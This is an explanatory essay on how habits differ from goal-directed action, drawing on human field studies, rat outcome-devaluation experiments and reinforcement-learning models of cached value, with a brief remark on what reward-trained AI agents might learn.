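# Habits tied to stable contexts, goals carried across situations, and the form cached value takes in people and AI agents

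## Means, goals, habits and stored value

A habit is a learned tendency to give a particular response in a particular context, without recalling the outcome that the response once served. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and pursues by whatever means are available. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how much behaviour is habitual and how much is goal-directed. The distinction now matters in artificial intelligence too, where engineers train programs by rewarding success and want to know what the programs learn.

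Habits and goals both develop from actions that have paid off, and they can look the same from the outside. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) gives the example of a person who buys a newspaper every morning with coffee. At first, the person wants to learn the news, or perhaps to waste some time, and buys a newspaper as a means to that goal. Over time, the purchase becomes part of the routine of buying coffee, and the person stops thinking about the news. Eventually, seeing the barista or ordering the coffee is enough to trigger the purchase. The person may still read the paper and even learn from it, but wanting to learn no longer explains the purchase.

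A second customer wants to be informed and will use any source that helps. She buys the same paper at the same counter on most mornings, but she also listens to the radio in the car, reads a rival paper on the train and asks her neighbours for news when the power is out. On an ordinary morning, someone watching the café couldn't tell the two customers apart. They differ in what they would do if something changed, so experiments on habits and goals mostly work by changing something.

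An action's context is the set of recurring features present when a person acts, such as the place, the time, the people and the preceding actions. For the first customer's purchase, these are the counter, the hour, the barista and the coffee order. A context is stable when its relevant features stay the same each time. An AI agent's context is its whole input, including its instructions, any documents or tool results, and the record of its own earlier steps.

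Wood and Neal describe habits as "the residue of past goal pursuit", which explains why most habits are useful. It also explains slips, as when a person sets out by car for the grocery store, reaches familiar streets and drives to work instead.

An action done without conscious thought is not necessarily a habit. A situation can also trigger a goal that the person never consciously chose, and the person then pursues this automatic goal flexibly. For example, someone whose goal of being healthy has been triggered might skip dessert on one occasion and go for a walk on another, whereas a habit is tied to one response. Psychologists disagree about whether habits are themselves a kind of automatic goal.

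### Means and ends

A means is an action, tool or intermediate state that an agent uses to reach something else. The newspaper is a means to the news. The news may also be a means. The second customer may trade shares and use the news to predict prices, and she may trade to pay for a house. An outcome can therefore be a goal, pursued by any route that works, and still matter only because of what it helps the agent reach.

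Philosophers describe this structure by distinguishing instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* lists "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value.

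Philosophers mainly want to know what deserves to be at the end of a chain of means and ends. For learned behaviour, the question is where the chain actually stops in a particular agent, which may be at something nobody would defend as an end. In 1903, G. E. Moore advised his readers to imagine a thing existing in absolute isolation and to judge whether its existence would still be good. An experimenter can run a roughly similar test on an agent by cutting a means off from everything it used to lead to and watching whether the agent still pursues it.

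### Cached value and planning

Past mornings must leave some trace in the customer to affect the next one. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two ways a brain could use past experience. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that deals with learning from reward.

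A cached value is a single stored number, learned from experience, that estimates the long-run reward an agent can expect from an action or state. To choose, the agent looks up the values of the available actions and favours the highest. This is quick, but the number holds no information about what the reward was. For example, a value of 0.9 for buying a newspaper at the counter doesn't record that the reward was reading the news.

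The other is planning, which means working out the consequences of the options at the time of choice. The customer who plans has to know that buying the paper puts it on the table, that opening it reveals the headlines, and that the headlines are worth having today. Because each choice leads to further choices, Daw and colleagues also call this tree search.

Both methods estimate the same quantity. Write Q(s, a) for the probability of eventually getting the reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible from then on. At every point before the end of the task,

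Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and "max" picks out the best action a′ available in each. An agent that plans computes the right-hand side, working out each Q there in the same way, and so on, until it reaches outcomes whose worth it can judge directly. An agent that relies on cached values looks up a stored estimate of the left-hand side.

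Planning takes a lot of computation because the possible sequences of actions multiply, and errors build up with each further step. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) add in *Deciding How To Decide* that planning also occupies attention and working memory. They measure this burden by the reward that could have been earned by spending the same time on something else. As a rough rule, they suggest that careful thought is worthwhile when a careful choice turns out much better than an average one and little would be gained by using the time differently.

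A cached value needs a rule to keep it up to date, and the simplest is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The bracket is the gap between what the agent received and the stored value, which was its prediction. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap each experience closes. If buying the paper has a stored value of 0.40, the learning rate is 0.1, and this morning's paper is worth 1, the new value is 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46.

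The cached value falls as slowly as it rises. Suppose it has reached 1 when the publisher replaces all the news with advertisements, so that a purchase now brings 0. The value drops to 0.9 after one purchase and 0.81 after two, and it takes seven to fall below 0.5. A customer who plans and hears about the change on the radio stops buying the next morning, but hearing about it doesn't change the cached value. In the model of Daw and colleagues, even an agent that has found out that the outcome is worthless keeps the old value until it takes the action again and gets the poor result.

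Daw and colleagues argue that the brain has both planning and cached values because each is more accurate in some conditions. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact immediately changes the estimates for every action that depends on it. Cached values catch up in accuracy after long practice at a simple task, where looking ahead adds little except error. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time.

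In a task with many steps, the reward arrives only at the end, so under the update rule as it stands the early steps get no reward. Learning methods of this kind solve the problem by using the stored value of the next situation in place of the missing reward. This is called bootstrapping. Once having the paper has a high value, whatever leads to having it gains value too. Value spreads backwards in this way from ends to means, and a means can acquire a high stored value of its own.

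Storing a value for a means differs from valuing the means for its own sake, because the stored number began as an estimate of what the means would bring. In practice, the difference can become small. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems commonly look a few steps ahead and use cached values for the rest. Such an agent could search ingeniously for a newspaper by every available route without ever checking whether the news was still worth having, and an observer would conclude that it wanted newspapers.

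A habit is not necessarily a cached value. Wood and Neal describe two possibilities. Repetition may link a context directly to a response without storing any value, or past rewards may give the context a value that then motivates the person to act. They thought there was too little evidence to choose between these and suspected that both might occur.

### Three tests

Outcome devaluation, which researchers developed on rats that had learned to press a lever for food, tests whether an agent keeps performing an action after the experimenter makes its outcome worthless. The experimenter withholds the outcome during the test, because the agent could otherwise learn from receiving it that the action is no longer worthwhile. The action was goal-directed if the agent stops at once, whereas continuing points to a habit.

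Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, describe an experiment with popcorn. In a local cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than people with a weak one, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. People with a strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a campus meeting room.

An experimenter can change both the value of an outcome and the causal link between the action and that outcome. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) uses the term "goal-directed" only for actions that respond to both kinds of change. For example, if a café began leaving free newspapers on every table, a customer who wanted the news would stop paying for one.

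Persistence is harder to interpret than stopping, because an action can persist for reasons other than habit, such as a failed devaluation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, a customer may keep buying a newspaper that no longer has news because they still enjoy the crossword.

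A second test is to move the agent to a new setting. A habit depends on its cues, so it should weaken when they disappear, whereas a goal should persist. Wood and Neal cite a study of students who transferred to a new university. Everyday habits such as reading the newspaper broke down when the move changed specific features of the context where students had performed them, and the students' goals did not explain the disruption.

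Whether a habit survives a change of setting depends on which features of the old setting prompt it. If ordering coffee is all that prompts someone to buy a newspaper, the habit may carry over to any café that sells papers. But a goal can lapse in a place that offers no occasion to pursue it. Testing behavior in a new setting therefore gives clear results only when the experimenter knows how the old one supported the behavior.

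The remaining test of whether an action comes from a habit or a goal is to block the usual route. If the newspaper rack is empty, the customer who buys a paper out of habit has no other response, while the customer who wants the news turns on the radio. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If he drinks it to get drunk, another drink with the same effect will do. If he drinks it out of habit, the beer is tied more to the occasion than to any effect he wants. Finding a substitute is good evidence of a goal, but failing to find one is weaker evidence of a habit, since the agent may not know of any other way to reach its goal.

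A means that has become a goal in its own right gives mixed test results, and no single test is enough to identify it. The share trader might sell everything and retire, so that prices no longer concern her. If she then loses interest in the news, it was only a means, however many places and routes she had used to get it. If she still seeks it everywhere, by radio when the paper is sold out, she has come to value being informed for itself. In both cases she would behave the same way in the new-setting and blocked-route tests, so only removing the further outcome separates them. That test alone would not distinguish the second case from a mere habit, because a customer with a habit also carries on.

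The claim that acting in many different contexts keeps behaviour under the control of a person's existing goals is therefore easy to confuse with the claim that it turns a means into a new goal. Showing that someone seeks information in every setting would support only the first claim.

The same situation is more pronounced for AI agents trained by reward on many kinds of task, because some means, such as gathering information or checking one's work, help in almost all of them. Training might leave such an agent with fixed responses to familiar inputs, or with a readiness to use these means whenever the task calls for them. It might also attach a stored value to the means themselves, which would apply even in new settings and in tasks where the means served no purpose.

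## How repetition in a stable setting forms human habits

People do much the same things in the same places. Wood and Neal describe diary studies in which volunteers noted once an hour, for several days, what they were doing. About 45% of the entries were things the person did in the same place almost every day.

Repetition alone is not evidence of habit. Someone who eats in the same canteen every day may be choosing it each time because they are hungry and it is cheap.

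### From repetition to triggering

A new driver buckles the seatbelt to be safe. Each time, the sight of the car's interior and the act of buckling are active in memory together, and the link between them gets slightly stronger. Wood and Neal place this learning in procedural memory, the slow-changing memory that also holds skills. Because each repetition adds so little, only pairings that recur often and consistently form a lasting link. After enough repetitions, getting into the car is enough to bring buckling to mind, and the driver does it without thinking about safety.

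Habits change slowly, so they can persist after people change their minds. Someone who resolves to give up sugar in coffee has a new goal at once, but the link between the cup and adding sugar is as strong as it was the day before, and one morning without sugar barely weakens it.

How much the setting varies also matters. An office worker who buys lunch in one canteen two hundred times links lunch with that canteen each time, while a travelling salesman who buys lunch in two hundred towns links it with each town only once. The salesman may still form a habit around whatever stays the same from town to town, such as the time of day or the chain restaurant by the motorway.

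Wood and Neal call the first of their two versions, the plain link between setting and response, direct cuing. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that fits this version. Habitual runners saw words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly to notice them, and running then came more readily to mind. Words for their running goals had no such effect.

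Wood and Neal acknowledge that thinking of running may not be enough to make someone go for a run. Most known effects of such thoughts change how people carry out something they have already decided to do. Nobody had yet shown, for example, that thinking of popcorn at the cinema is enough to make a person buy some.

The second version, motivated cuing, adds the motivation missing from the first, because the setting has taken on value from past rewards. Wood and Neal cite an experiment in which monkeys learned that a light meant they could get a drop of juice by responding. At first, cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, fired when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on. Brain imaging shows that as people practise reward tasks, their brains similarly respond more to cues that signal a chance of reward.

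The value attached to the setting is cached. A regular popcorn eater who walks into a cinema would therefore feel a diffuse pull towards doing the usual thing, and the pull would be no weaker when the popcorn was bad. For this reason, Wood and Neal classify motivated cuing as habit rather than goal pursuit.

Direct cuing needs only repetition, whereas motivated cuing also needs reward. *Habits, Quick and Easy* (2019), a survey covering 25 everyday behaviours, looked separately at exercise, hand-washing, smoking and taking medication. For all four, people who acted often and in stable contexts reported more automatic behaviour. Reward was also associated with automaticity, except in smoking. This is only weak evidence that reward plays a role, because people may well come to describe a behaviour as rewarding once they do it without effort.

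Wood and Neal mention a further possibility, from the psychologists Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts, that good feelings attach to the idea of the response rather than to the setting. The person would then value the response in any setting that brought it to mind, not only in one familiar place, which comes closer to what valuing a means for itself would require.

### Past behaviour against intention

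The oldest evidence for habits outside the laboratory comes from studies that predict behaviour. Researchers ask people how often they have done something and whether they intend to do it again, then ask some weeks later what they did. Once intention is known, past behaviour should add little to the prediction unless people are acting from habit.

Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled 64 studies. In 11 of the 13 that reported the analysis, past behaviour predicted later behaviour even after controlling for intention. Ouellette and Wood then distinguished behaviours that people could do daily or weekly in a stable context, such as wearing a seatbelt, attending class, drinking milk and going to church, from those that came up once or twice a year in an unstable context, such as voting, giving blood and getting a flu shot.

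| | Frequent, stable context | Rare, unstable context |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of past behaviour | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Weight of intention | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of past with later behaviour | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of intention with later behaviour | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of past behaviour with intention | 0.70 | 0.40 |

For frequent behaviour in stable contexts, past behaviour predicts later behaviour more strongly than intention does. For rare behaviour in unstable contexts, intention has about five times the weight of past behaviour. A predictor's weight is the number of standard deviations by which later behaviour rises when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed.

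The correlations call for some care in reading this. Intention on its own predicts later behaviour almost as well in the frequent cases (0.59) as in the rare ones (0.67). Its weight falls because of the overlap between the predictors. With r for each correlation, and I, P and B for intention, past behaviour and later behaviour,

weight of intention = (r(I,B) − r(P,I) × r(P,B)) / (1 − r(P,I)²)

For the frequent behaviours this gives a weight for intention of (0.59 − 0.70 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.28, which matches the reported 0.27 up to rounding. Regular churchgoers mostly intend to go to church, so their intentions predict their attendance but add little to what past attendance already predicts. A small weight for intention therefore doesn't mean that people act against their intentions, and the pooled figures can't show what would happen if intention and past behaviour conflicted.

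The effects of frequency and stability also cannot be separated in these results. The coders who classified the behaviours found that the frequent ones were nearly always the stable ones too, so Ouellette and Wood merged the two ratings and set aside the few behaviours that didn't fit. Perhaps people act on intention when they vote or give blood only because they do these things too seldom to form a habit. The coders also rated behaviours in general, not the circumstances of the people in each study. The comparison uses eight results for one group and six for the other, and the results within each group varied more than chance would explain.

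The difference in follow-up times is a smaller concern. The researchers waited about 80 days on average to follow up the rare behaviours, compared with 50 to 56 for the frequent ones. But a longer wait should weaken both predictors, and intention came out stronger.

Danner, Aarts and de Vries (2008), in *Habit vs. Intention in the Prediction of Future Behaviour*, examined when intentions stop predicting what people do. Their two correlational studies measured separately how often people had acted and how stable the context was. Intentions stopped predicting behaviour only when people had acted often and in a stable context. When people had acted often but in varying contexts, their intentions still predicted what they did, so frequency alone did not weaken the link between intention and behaviour.

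Of the prediction studies, the one by Danner and colleagues bears most directly on the effect of varied contexts. It suggests that a person can do something hundreds of times and still be doing it on purpose, as long as the circumstances keep changing. They did not examine whether the repetition also made people value the action for its own sake.

In *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, Ji and Wood (2007) looked for conflicts between intention and habit. They asked 117 students in one study and 116 in another to keep a diary for seven days, recording whether they bought fast food or watched the television news. The second group also recorded bus rides. At the start of the week, the students stated their intentions, estimated how often they did each thing, and rated how constant the place, time, people they were with and their own mood usually were. Intentions guided only the students with weak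 habits. Students with strong habits kept buying fast food and watching the news even when they had said they intended otherwise.

### What the habit scores measure

Icek Ajzen, whose theory of planned behaviour explains action by attitudes and intentions, has long objected to explaining behaviour by habit. He argued that saying someone is on time because she tends to be punctual explains nothing, since being punctual just means being on time. A person's past behaviour reflects everything that has made her act, including her tastes, schedule and friends. If those persist, the behaviour will too, whether or not she has formed a habit.

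Ji and Wood reply that the objection explains too little of the pattern. Lasting tastes, or a wish to give consistent answers on questionnaires, could make past behaviour a good predictor for everybody, but they would not obviously stop intentions from predicting behaviour only in people who act often in stable settings. Ji and Wood also checked other explanations. Students with strong habits might have been less certain of their intentions, or might have intended something broader, such as getting to class rather than catching a particular bus. Neither possibility accounted for the result, and nor did the way students worked out how often they had acted.

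When students in the first study were asked how often they bought fast food, 78% used a general rate, such as once a day, and only 17% recalled particular occasions. Their answers were therefore partly statements about what sort of person they were. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit*, Katy Milkman, who studies behaviour change at the Wharton School, calls self-reports of behaviour such as dieting and exercise inaccurate. Questions about automaticity have a further difficulty, because people must report on something they do without paying attention.

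The usual habit score multiplies frequency by stability, so it can give the same score to people who behave differently. Wood, Tam and Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, scored frequency from 0 (never) to 3 (just about every day) and constancy of place from 0 to 3. Someone who reads the paper daily but rarely in the same place scores 3 × 1 = 3. Someone who reads it once a month, always in the same armchair, scores 1 × 3 = 3. The theory gives no reason to think these two people have equally strong habits, and Danner and colleagues would expect the first person's behaviour to follow intention. *A Pragmatic Behavior-Based Habit Index for Adherence to Nebulized Treatments*, which develops a score of this type for people with cystic fibrosis, concedes that this trade-off between frequency and stability is an untested assumption. It also notes that a person can have a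 habit without acting on it.

Still, stability does improve the score. When Wood and colleagues reran their analyses with frequency alone, most of their findings disappeared.

### Varying the setting during practice

Correlations don't show whether stable settings produce habits or whether people with orderly lives tend to have both. An experiment can test this by telling some people to vary the setting and others to keep it fixed. Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2022) did this in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* with 95 university students, who each tried to build a new study habit over six weeks. The students chose a task of 3 to 30 minutes, such as summarising a lecture. One group did it in the same place and at the same point in the day. The other had to vary both, so that the last five places and the last five times were all different. After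 every session, the students rated how automatic it had felt, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how closely the context matched that of earlier sessions.

The instructions worked. The stable group rated the sameness of its context at 8.1 on average, and the variable group at 3.0. But the groups did not differ reliably in automaticity. The variable group scored an estimated 0.41 points lower (95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher). With fewer than 50 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

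The paper's title is based on a different comparison, between days for the same student. On days when the context was more like the usual one, students reported that their sessions were slightly more automatic, by 0.07 points for each point of sameness. This link came entirely from the stable group, where it was 0.18 points, and was about zero in the variable group. The 218 users of a habit-building app, who had not been told to vary anything, showed the same day-to-day link.

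This correlation may be weak evidence that a stable setting forms habits. Students rated both the context and the automaticity just after the session, and one of the three context questions asked whether the "physical as well as mental" context had been the same. A student whose mind wandered might rate both lower, so the ratings could be correlated even if the room had no effect.

The variable group did become more automatic with practice. Stojanovic and colleagues point out that having to choose a new place every day makes people plan, which may have kept the group going when it would otherwise have lapsed. The course credit the students were promised may have helped too. Stojanovic and colleagues also distinguish between starting an action automatically and carrying it out automatically, which suggests another explanation. A student who has summarised twenty lectures may summarise the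 next one fluently in any room, while still having to decide each day to begin. Some of the context also stayed the same, since every session had the same kind of notes and the same task, and either could serve as a cue wherever the student worked.

### Changing the setting after the habit has formed

In a study that Wood and Neal cite, Wood and colleagues questioned 115 students about exercise, newspapers and television one month before they moved to a new university and again one month after. For each behaviour, the researchers examined the students' habits at the old university alongside changes in location, company, what their roommates did, and how different the circumstances felt overall.

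After moving to a new university, students with strong exercise habits kept them if they exercised in the same kind of place as before, such as a gym or at home, and largely lost them if the kind of place changed. A change of place had little effect on students whose exercise habits had been weak. Newspaper habits depended on company, and students who had been used to reading the paper with others kept the habit if they still did so.

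The study also found that among students with strong exercise habits who felt that little had changed, intention did not usefully predict how much they exercised, and the estimated slope was slightly negative (−0.16). Among students with equally strong habits who felt that a good deal had changed, each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale went with roughly half a standard deviation more exercise, a closer link than among students who had never had much of a habit. After a change of setting, people's behaviour thus seems to depend again on what they currently want, which for some of these students meant exercising more.

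The study has two limits concerning cues. It did not assign students to changed or unchanged settings, and a student who cares about exercise may be better at finding a gym like the old one. Wood and colleagues could also identify only after the fact which features mattered for which behaviour. None of the features they measured explained breakfast habits, but they learned from talking to students that many ate breakfast at a set time, which the questionnaire had not covered. When researchers can search among several features for one that fits, some feature will often fit by chance.

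The popcorn experiment that Wood and Rünger cite was more tightly controlled. Experimenters have had little success creating habits in the laboratory, so Neal and colleagues studied one that people already had. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people got popcorn in a campus meeting room and watched music videos. The researchers randomly assigned people to get popcorn made an hour earlier or popcorn that was a week old. They weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

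In the cinema, people who seldom ate popcorn there ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale, and people with moderate habits ate 20 points less. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, and the 10-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet they rated the stale popcorn as low as everyone else did. In the meeting room, even the strong-habit group ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn.

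In a second experiment, everyone stayed in the cinema, but some people had to eat with their non-dominant hand. This disrupted the habit, and strong-habit eaters in this group ate less stale popcorn than fresh. So a habit also depends on performing the action in the usual way.

The results fit the theory, but the statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The test comparing all the groups at once gave a p-value of 0.043, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and it rose to 0.07 when the researchers controlled for how much people liked the popcorn. Strong-habit eaters may also have eaten a little less when the popcorn was stale, since a 10-point gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real difference. The researchers randomly assigned who got stale popcorn, but not who sat in the cinema. The cinema group had come to see a film, whereas the others had answered a flyer.

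The experiment also does not distinguish between Wood and Neal's two versions, since 15 minutes of bad popcorn would hardly lower any reward value that the cinema had acquired over the years.

### Fixed or flexible routines

If stable settings build habits, paying people to act at a fixed time should leave a more durable habit than paying them to act whenever they like. Beshears, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* with 2,508 Google employees who wanted to exercise more. Every employee first chose the two-hour window that would suit them best and got a reminder just before it each working day. For four weeks, the experimenters paid some employees $3 or $7 for each day they went to a company gym within their window, and paid others the same amounts for going at any time. A control group got no payment.

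The flexible payments increased exercise by 0.19 visits a week, as expected, because they rewarded more visits. In the four weeks after the payments stopped, the flexible groups still made 0.10 more visits a week and were 6 percentage points more likely to go at least once in a given week. The difference was about the same size five to ten weeks after the payments ended, and after that it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

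Beshears and colleagues also compared employees offered $7 for visits at fixed times with employees offered $3 for visits at any time. They expected the two offers to produce about the same number of visits, and they did. While the payments lasted, the $7 group went 0.69 times a week more than the control group, and the $3 group went 0.58 times more. The timing of the visits was very different, because the $7 group added nearly one visit a week inside its time window and cut back on visits outside it. After the payments ended, the $7 group lost 0.14 more visits a week than the $3 group, though it should have kept more of its exercise if routine builds habit.

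This result counts against routine less than it seems to, because the fixed-time group started from a slightly higher level, and Beshears and colleagues estimate that both groups ended up about 0.2 visits a week above the control group. Fixed times brought no advantage, but they don't seem to have been much of a disadvantage either.

Beshears and colleagues explain the result with a simple two-period model. In each period a person can go to the gym at the planned time, at some other time, or not at all. Going at either kind of time makes that kind of time more attractive in the next period. Paying only for planned visits encourages those visits, but it also draws people away from visits they would have made at other times, which would also have grown into habits. It therefore works better than paying for visits at any time only if the planned time is usually the best opportunity. This was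 not the case at Google, where employees who were free to go when they liked made only about half of their visits within the window they had picked as ideal, and 64% of them could have picked a better one.

The experiment is a poor test of whether variety prevents habits, because the flexible groups could vary only the hour of their visits. They went to the same workplace gyms, had the same machines available and received the same daily reminder. Beshears and colleagues also counted visits, which would rise equally whether employees had formed a habit or had just discovered that they liked the gym.

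Four weeks may in any case be too short. In *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) estimated how long habits take to form without questionnaires, using more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. For each person, they used a program to find the circumstances that best predicted whether the person would act, and to measure how accurate the predictions were over time. The researchers considered a habit formed when the person's behaviour had become about as predictable as it would get.

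Gym habits took about six months to form on average and hand-washing habits took a few weeks, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. Hospital staff wash their hands many times in a shift, while few people go to the gym more than a few times a week, so the two habits may differ less in the repetitions they need than in the time they take. According to Caltech's announcement of the study, 69% of gym-goers favoured particular days of the week, but the time of day had no effect on whether a gym habit formed. If so, Beshears and colleagues paid the employees in their study to keep to a time of day that matters little for gym habits, and paying them to go on particular days might have worked better.

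Records of this sort avoid the faults of memory, but predictable behaviour is not necessarily habitual, and neither is frequent behaviour. A person whose only free evening is Tuesday will predictably go to the gym on Tuesdays, but by deliberate choice. Buyalskaya and colleagues have one piece of evidence that predictability reflects more than such choices. A programme to promote gym attendance had less effect on the more predictable members. They liken this to the laboratory finding that habits persist when the reward loses its value. But the predictable members may already have been going about as often as they could.

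## What rats carry from one setting to another

The people who moved university or ate stale popcorn had formed their habits long before researchers studied them. With rats, an experimenter can create the habit, choosing where and how long the animal practises, and then move the animal to another setting. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews a series of such experiments from Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont.

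### Making the pellet worthless

Hungry rats learn to press a lever that delivers food pellets. To test whether a rat presses for the sake of the pellets, the experimenter makes the pellets repulsive while the lever is out of reach. Steinfeld (2019) describes the procedure in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, a thesis that Bouton supervised. The rat gets free pellets and, at the end of the session, an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it nauseous. After a few rounds it stops eating the pellets. Control rats get as many injections and roughly as many pellets, but on different days, so they keep eating them.

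The lever then comes back but delivers no pellets, so the aversion can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. If pressing is goal-directed, rats with the aversion press less than control rats, whereas if it is a habit, both groups press the same amount.

In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams found that the aversion reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in rats that had earned 500. Other researchers lower a food's value by letting the animal eat its fill before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for example, mice had 45 minutes to drink one flavour of a nutritional shake. Mice with little training then pressed less if they had drunk the flavour they had worked for than if they had drunk a different one.

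The test identifies a habit by finding no difference, and a small experiment can miss a difference that exists. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) tried to supply positive evidence. They taught rats to make one response to one signal and a second response to another. The rats ignored devaluation and still matched each response to its signal. Because both responses led to the same food, the rats could not have chosen between them by thinking of the food.

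Long training doesn't always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that actions stayed goal-directed in many devaluation studies even after extensive practice, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food.

### The same lever in another chamber

In the Vermont experiments, a context is a set of chambers with its own smell, floor and look. In Steinfeld's experiments, one set smelled of vinegar and had floor bars of alternating thickness, while another smelled of Vicks VapoRub and had even bars and a green stripe. The rats spent equal time in each chamber, but the lever was present only where the design called for it. Steinfeld also gave the pellets and injections in every chamber he used for testing, so a rat wouldn't find the pellets disgusting in one place and acceptable in another.

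Eric Thrailkill and Bouton published the first of these experiments in 2015. They trained some rats briefly and others extensively, gave half of each group the aversion, and tested all of them both in the training chamber and in one where they had never pressed. Every group pressed less in the second chamber. Among the briefly trained rats, the aversion reduced pressing by the same amount in both chambers.

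Suppose, with invented numbers, that control rats press 20 times a minute in their own chamber and rats with the aversion press 12 times. If moving to another chamber lowers these rates to 15 and 7, the gap is still 8, but the pressing that persists despite the aversion has fallen from 12 to 7. Thrailkill and Bouton interpreted the gap as the goal-directed part of the behaviour and the remaining pressing as a habit that had begun to form early in training. On this reading, the goal-directed part transfers completely and the habit only partly.

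Thrailkill and Bouton's extensively trained rats showed no effect of the aversion in either chamber. Changing chambers weakened the habit without making the rats sensitive to the pellets' value again. Steinfeld gave 16 rats 12 sessions in one chamber, enough to earn 360 pellets, and then tested them in another. On the first day there, rats with the aversion pressed much less than the others, so pressing was goal-directed again. The difference disappeared on the second day, which Steinfeld found hard to explain. When the rats returned to the training chamber, the aversion made no difference, as expected of a habit. Steinfeld suggests that his result may differ from the 2015 one because Thrailkill and Bouton let their rats press in both chambers on the test day and he did not.

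He next trained rats in two chambers. They earned 90 pellets in the first, which normally leaves pressing goal-directed, and then 360 in the second. The aversion clearly reduced pressing in the first chamber but not in the second. In a further experiment, Steinfeld trained 48 rats in the same way and tested half of them in the first chamber and half in a third, where they had never pressed. He also tested all of them in the second. Pressing was equally goal-directed in the first and third chambers. Leaving the chamber where the habit had formed was therefore enough to make pressing goal-directed, even if the rats did not return to the chamber where they had first learned to press.

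The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. In the two-chamber experiment, the aversion lowered pressing by 1.2 standard deviations in the first chamber and by 0.6 in the second. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.25). In the larger experiment, the effect was about 1.1 standard deviations in both the first and third chambers. The test statistic for the second chamber implies an effect of about 0.5, and again the chambers did not differ reliably. The results support the claim that the pellets' value mattered a good deal outside the chamber where the rats had trained for a long time. It is uncertain whether the value mattered less inside that chamber or not at all.

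Bouton describes similar results from a design that added a phase of unrewarded pressing. Rats with long training in one chamber stopped pressing in a second, where pressing went unrewarded. When moved to a third chamber, they pressed again, and their pressing was goal-directed. Briefly trained rats remained goal-directed in every chamber.

Rats carry to a new chamber the knowledge that pressing the lever brings pellets, and how much they press there depends on what the pellets are now worth to them. This doesn't imply that they have come to value pressing for its own sake. If they had, they should have kept pressing in every chamber after the pellets became repulsive, but they pressed less. Some pressing survived the aversion and could reflect a liking for the lever, but in the 2015 experiment this remaining pressing shrank when the rats moved to a different chamber. If a cached value was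 keeping the rats at the lever, it was mostly attached to the place.

However, these experiments trained rats in only one or two chambers, always for food, and were not designed to create a desire for pressing. To test whether varied use turns a means into a goal, an experimenter would have to train rats to press in many chambers and for many kinds of reward, and then make all the rewards worthless.

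Goal-directed knowledge also depends on setting. Sydney Trask and Bouton taught rats in one chamber that pressing a lever earned one food and pulling a chain earned another, and reversed the pairing in a second chamber. After the researchers made one food repulsive, the rats avoided whichever response had earned it in the chamber they were in.

Some settings disturb goal-directed control even over an action learned elsewhere. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, 28 well-fed rats ate junk food in one chamber and ordinary chow in another. The rats, now hungry, then learned in a third chamber to press two levers for two new foods. When tested in the junk-food chamber, they pressed out of habit, even though they had never pressed a lever there and so could not have formed the habit in that chamber. The finding that a briefly trained action stays goal-directed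 everywhere comes from neutral chambers and may not hold in places where the animal has a strong history.

### When the reward is certain

In experiments by Thrailkill, Bouton and colleagues, whether rats formed a habit depended on more than practice. The researchers trained rats to press a lever while a 30-second tone played, with a pellet available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. After 66 sessions and more than a thousand pellets, pressing was still goal-directed, whereas rats that can press throughout a session form a habit after about 360 pellets.

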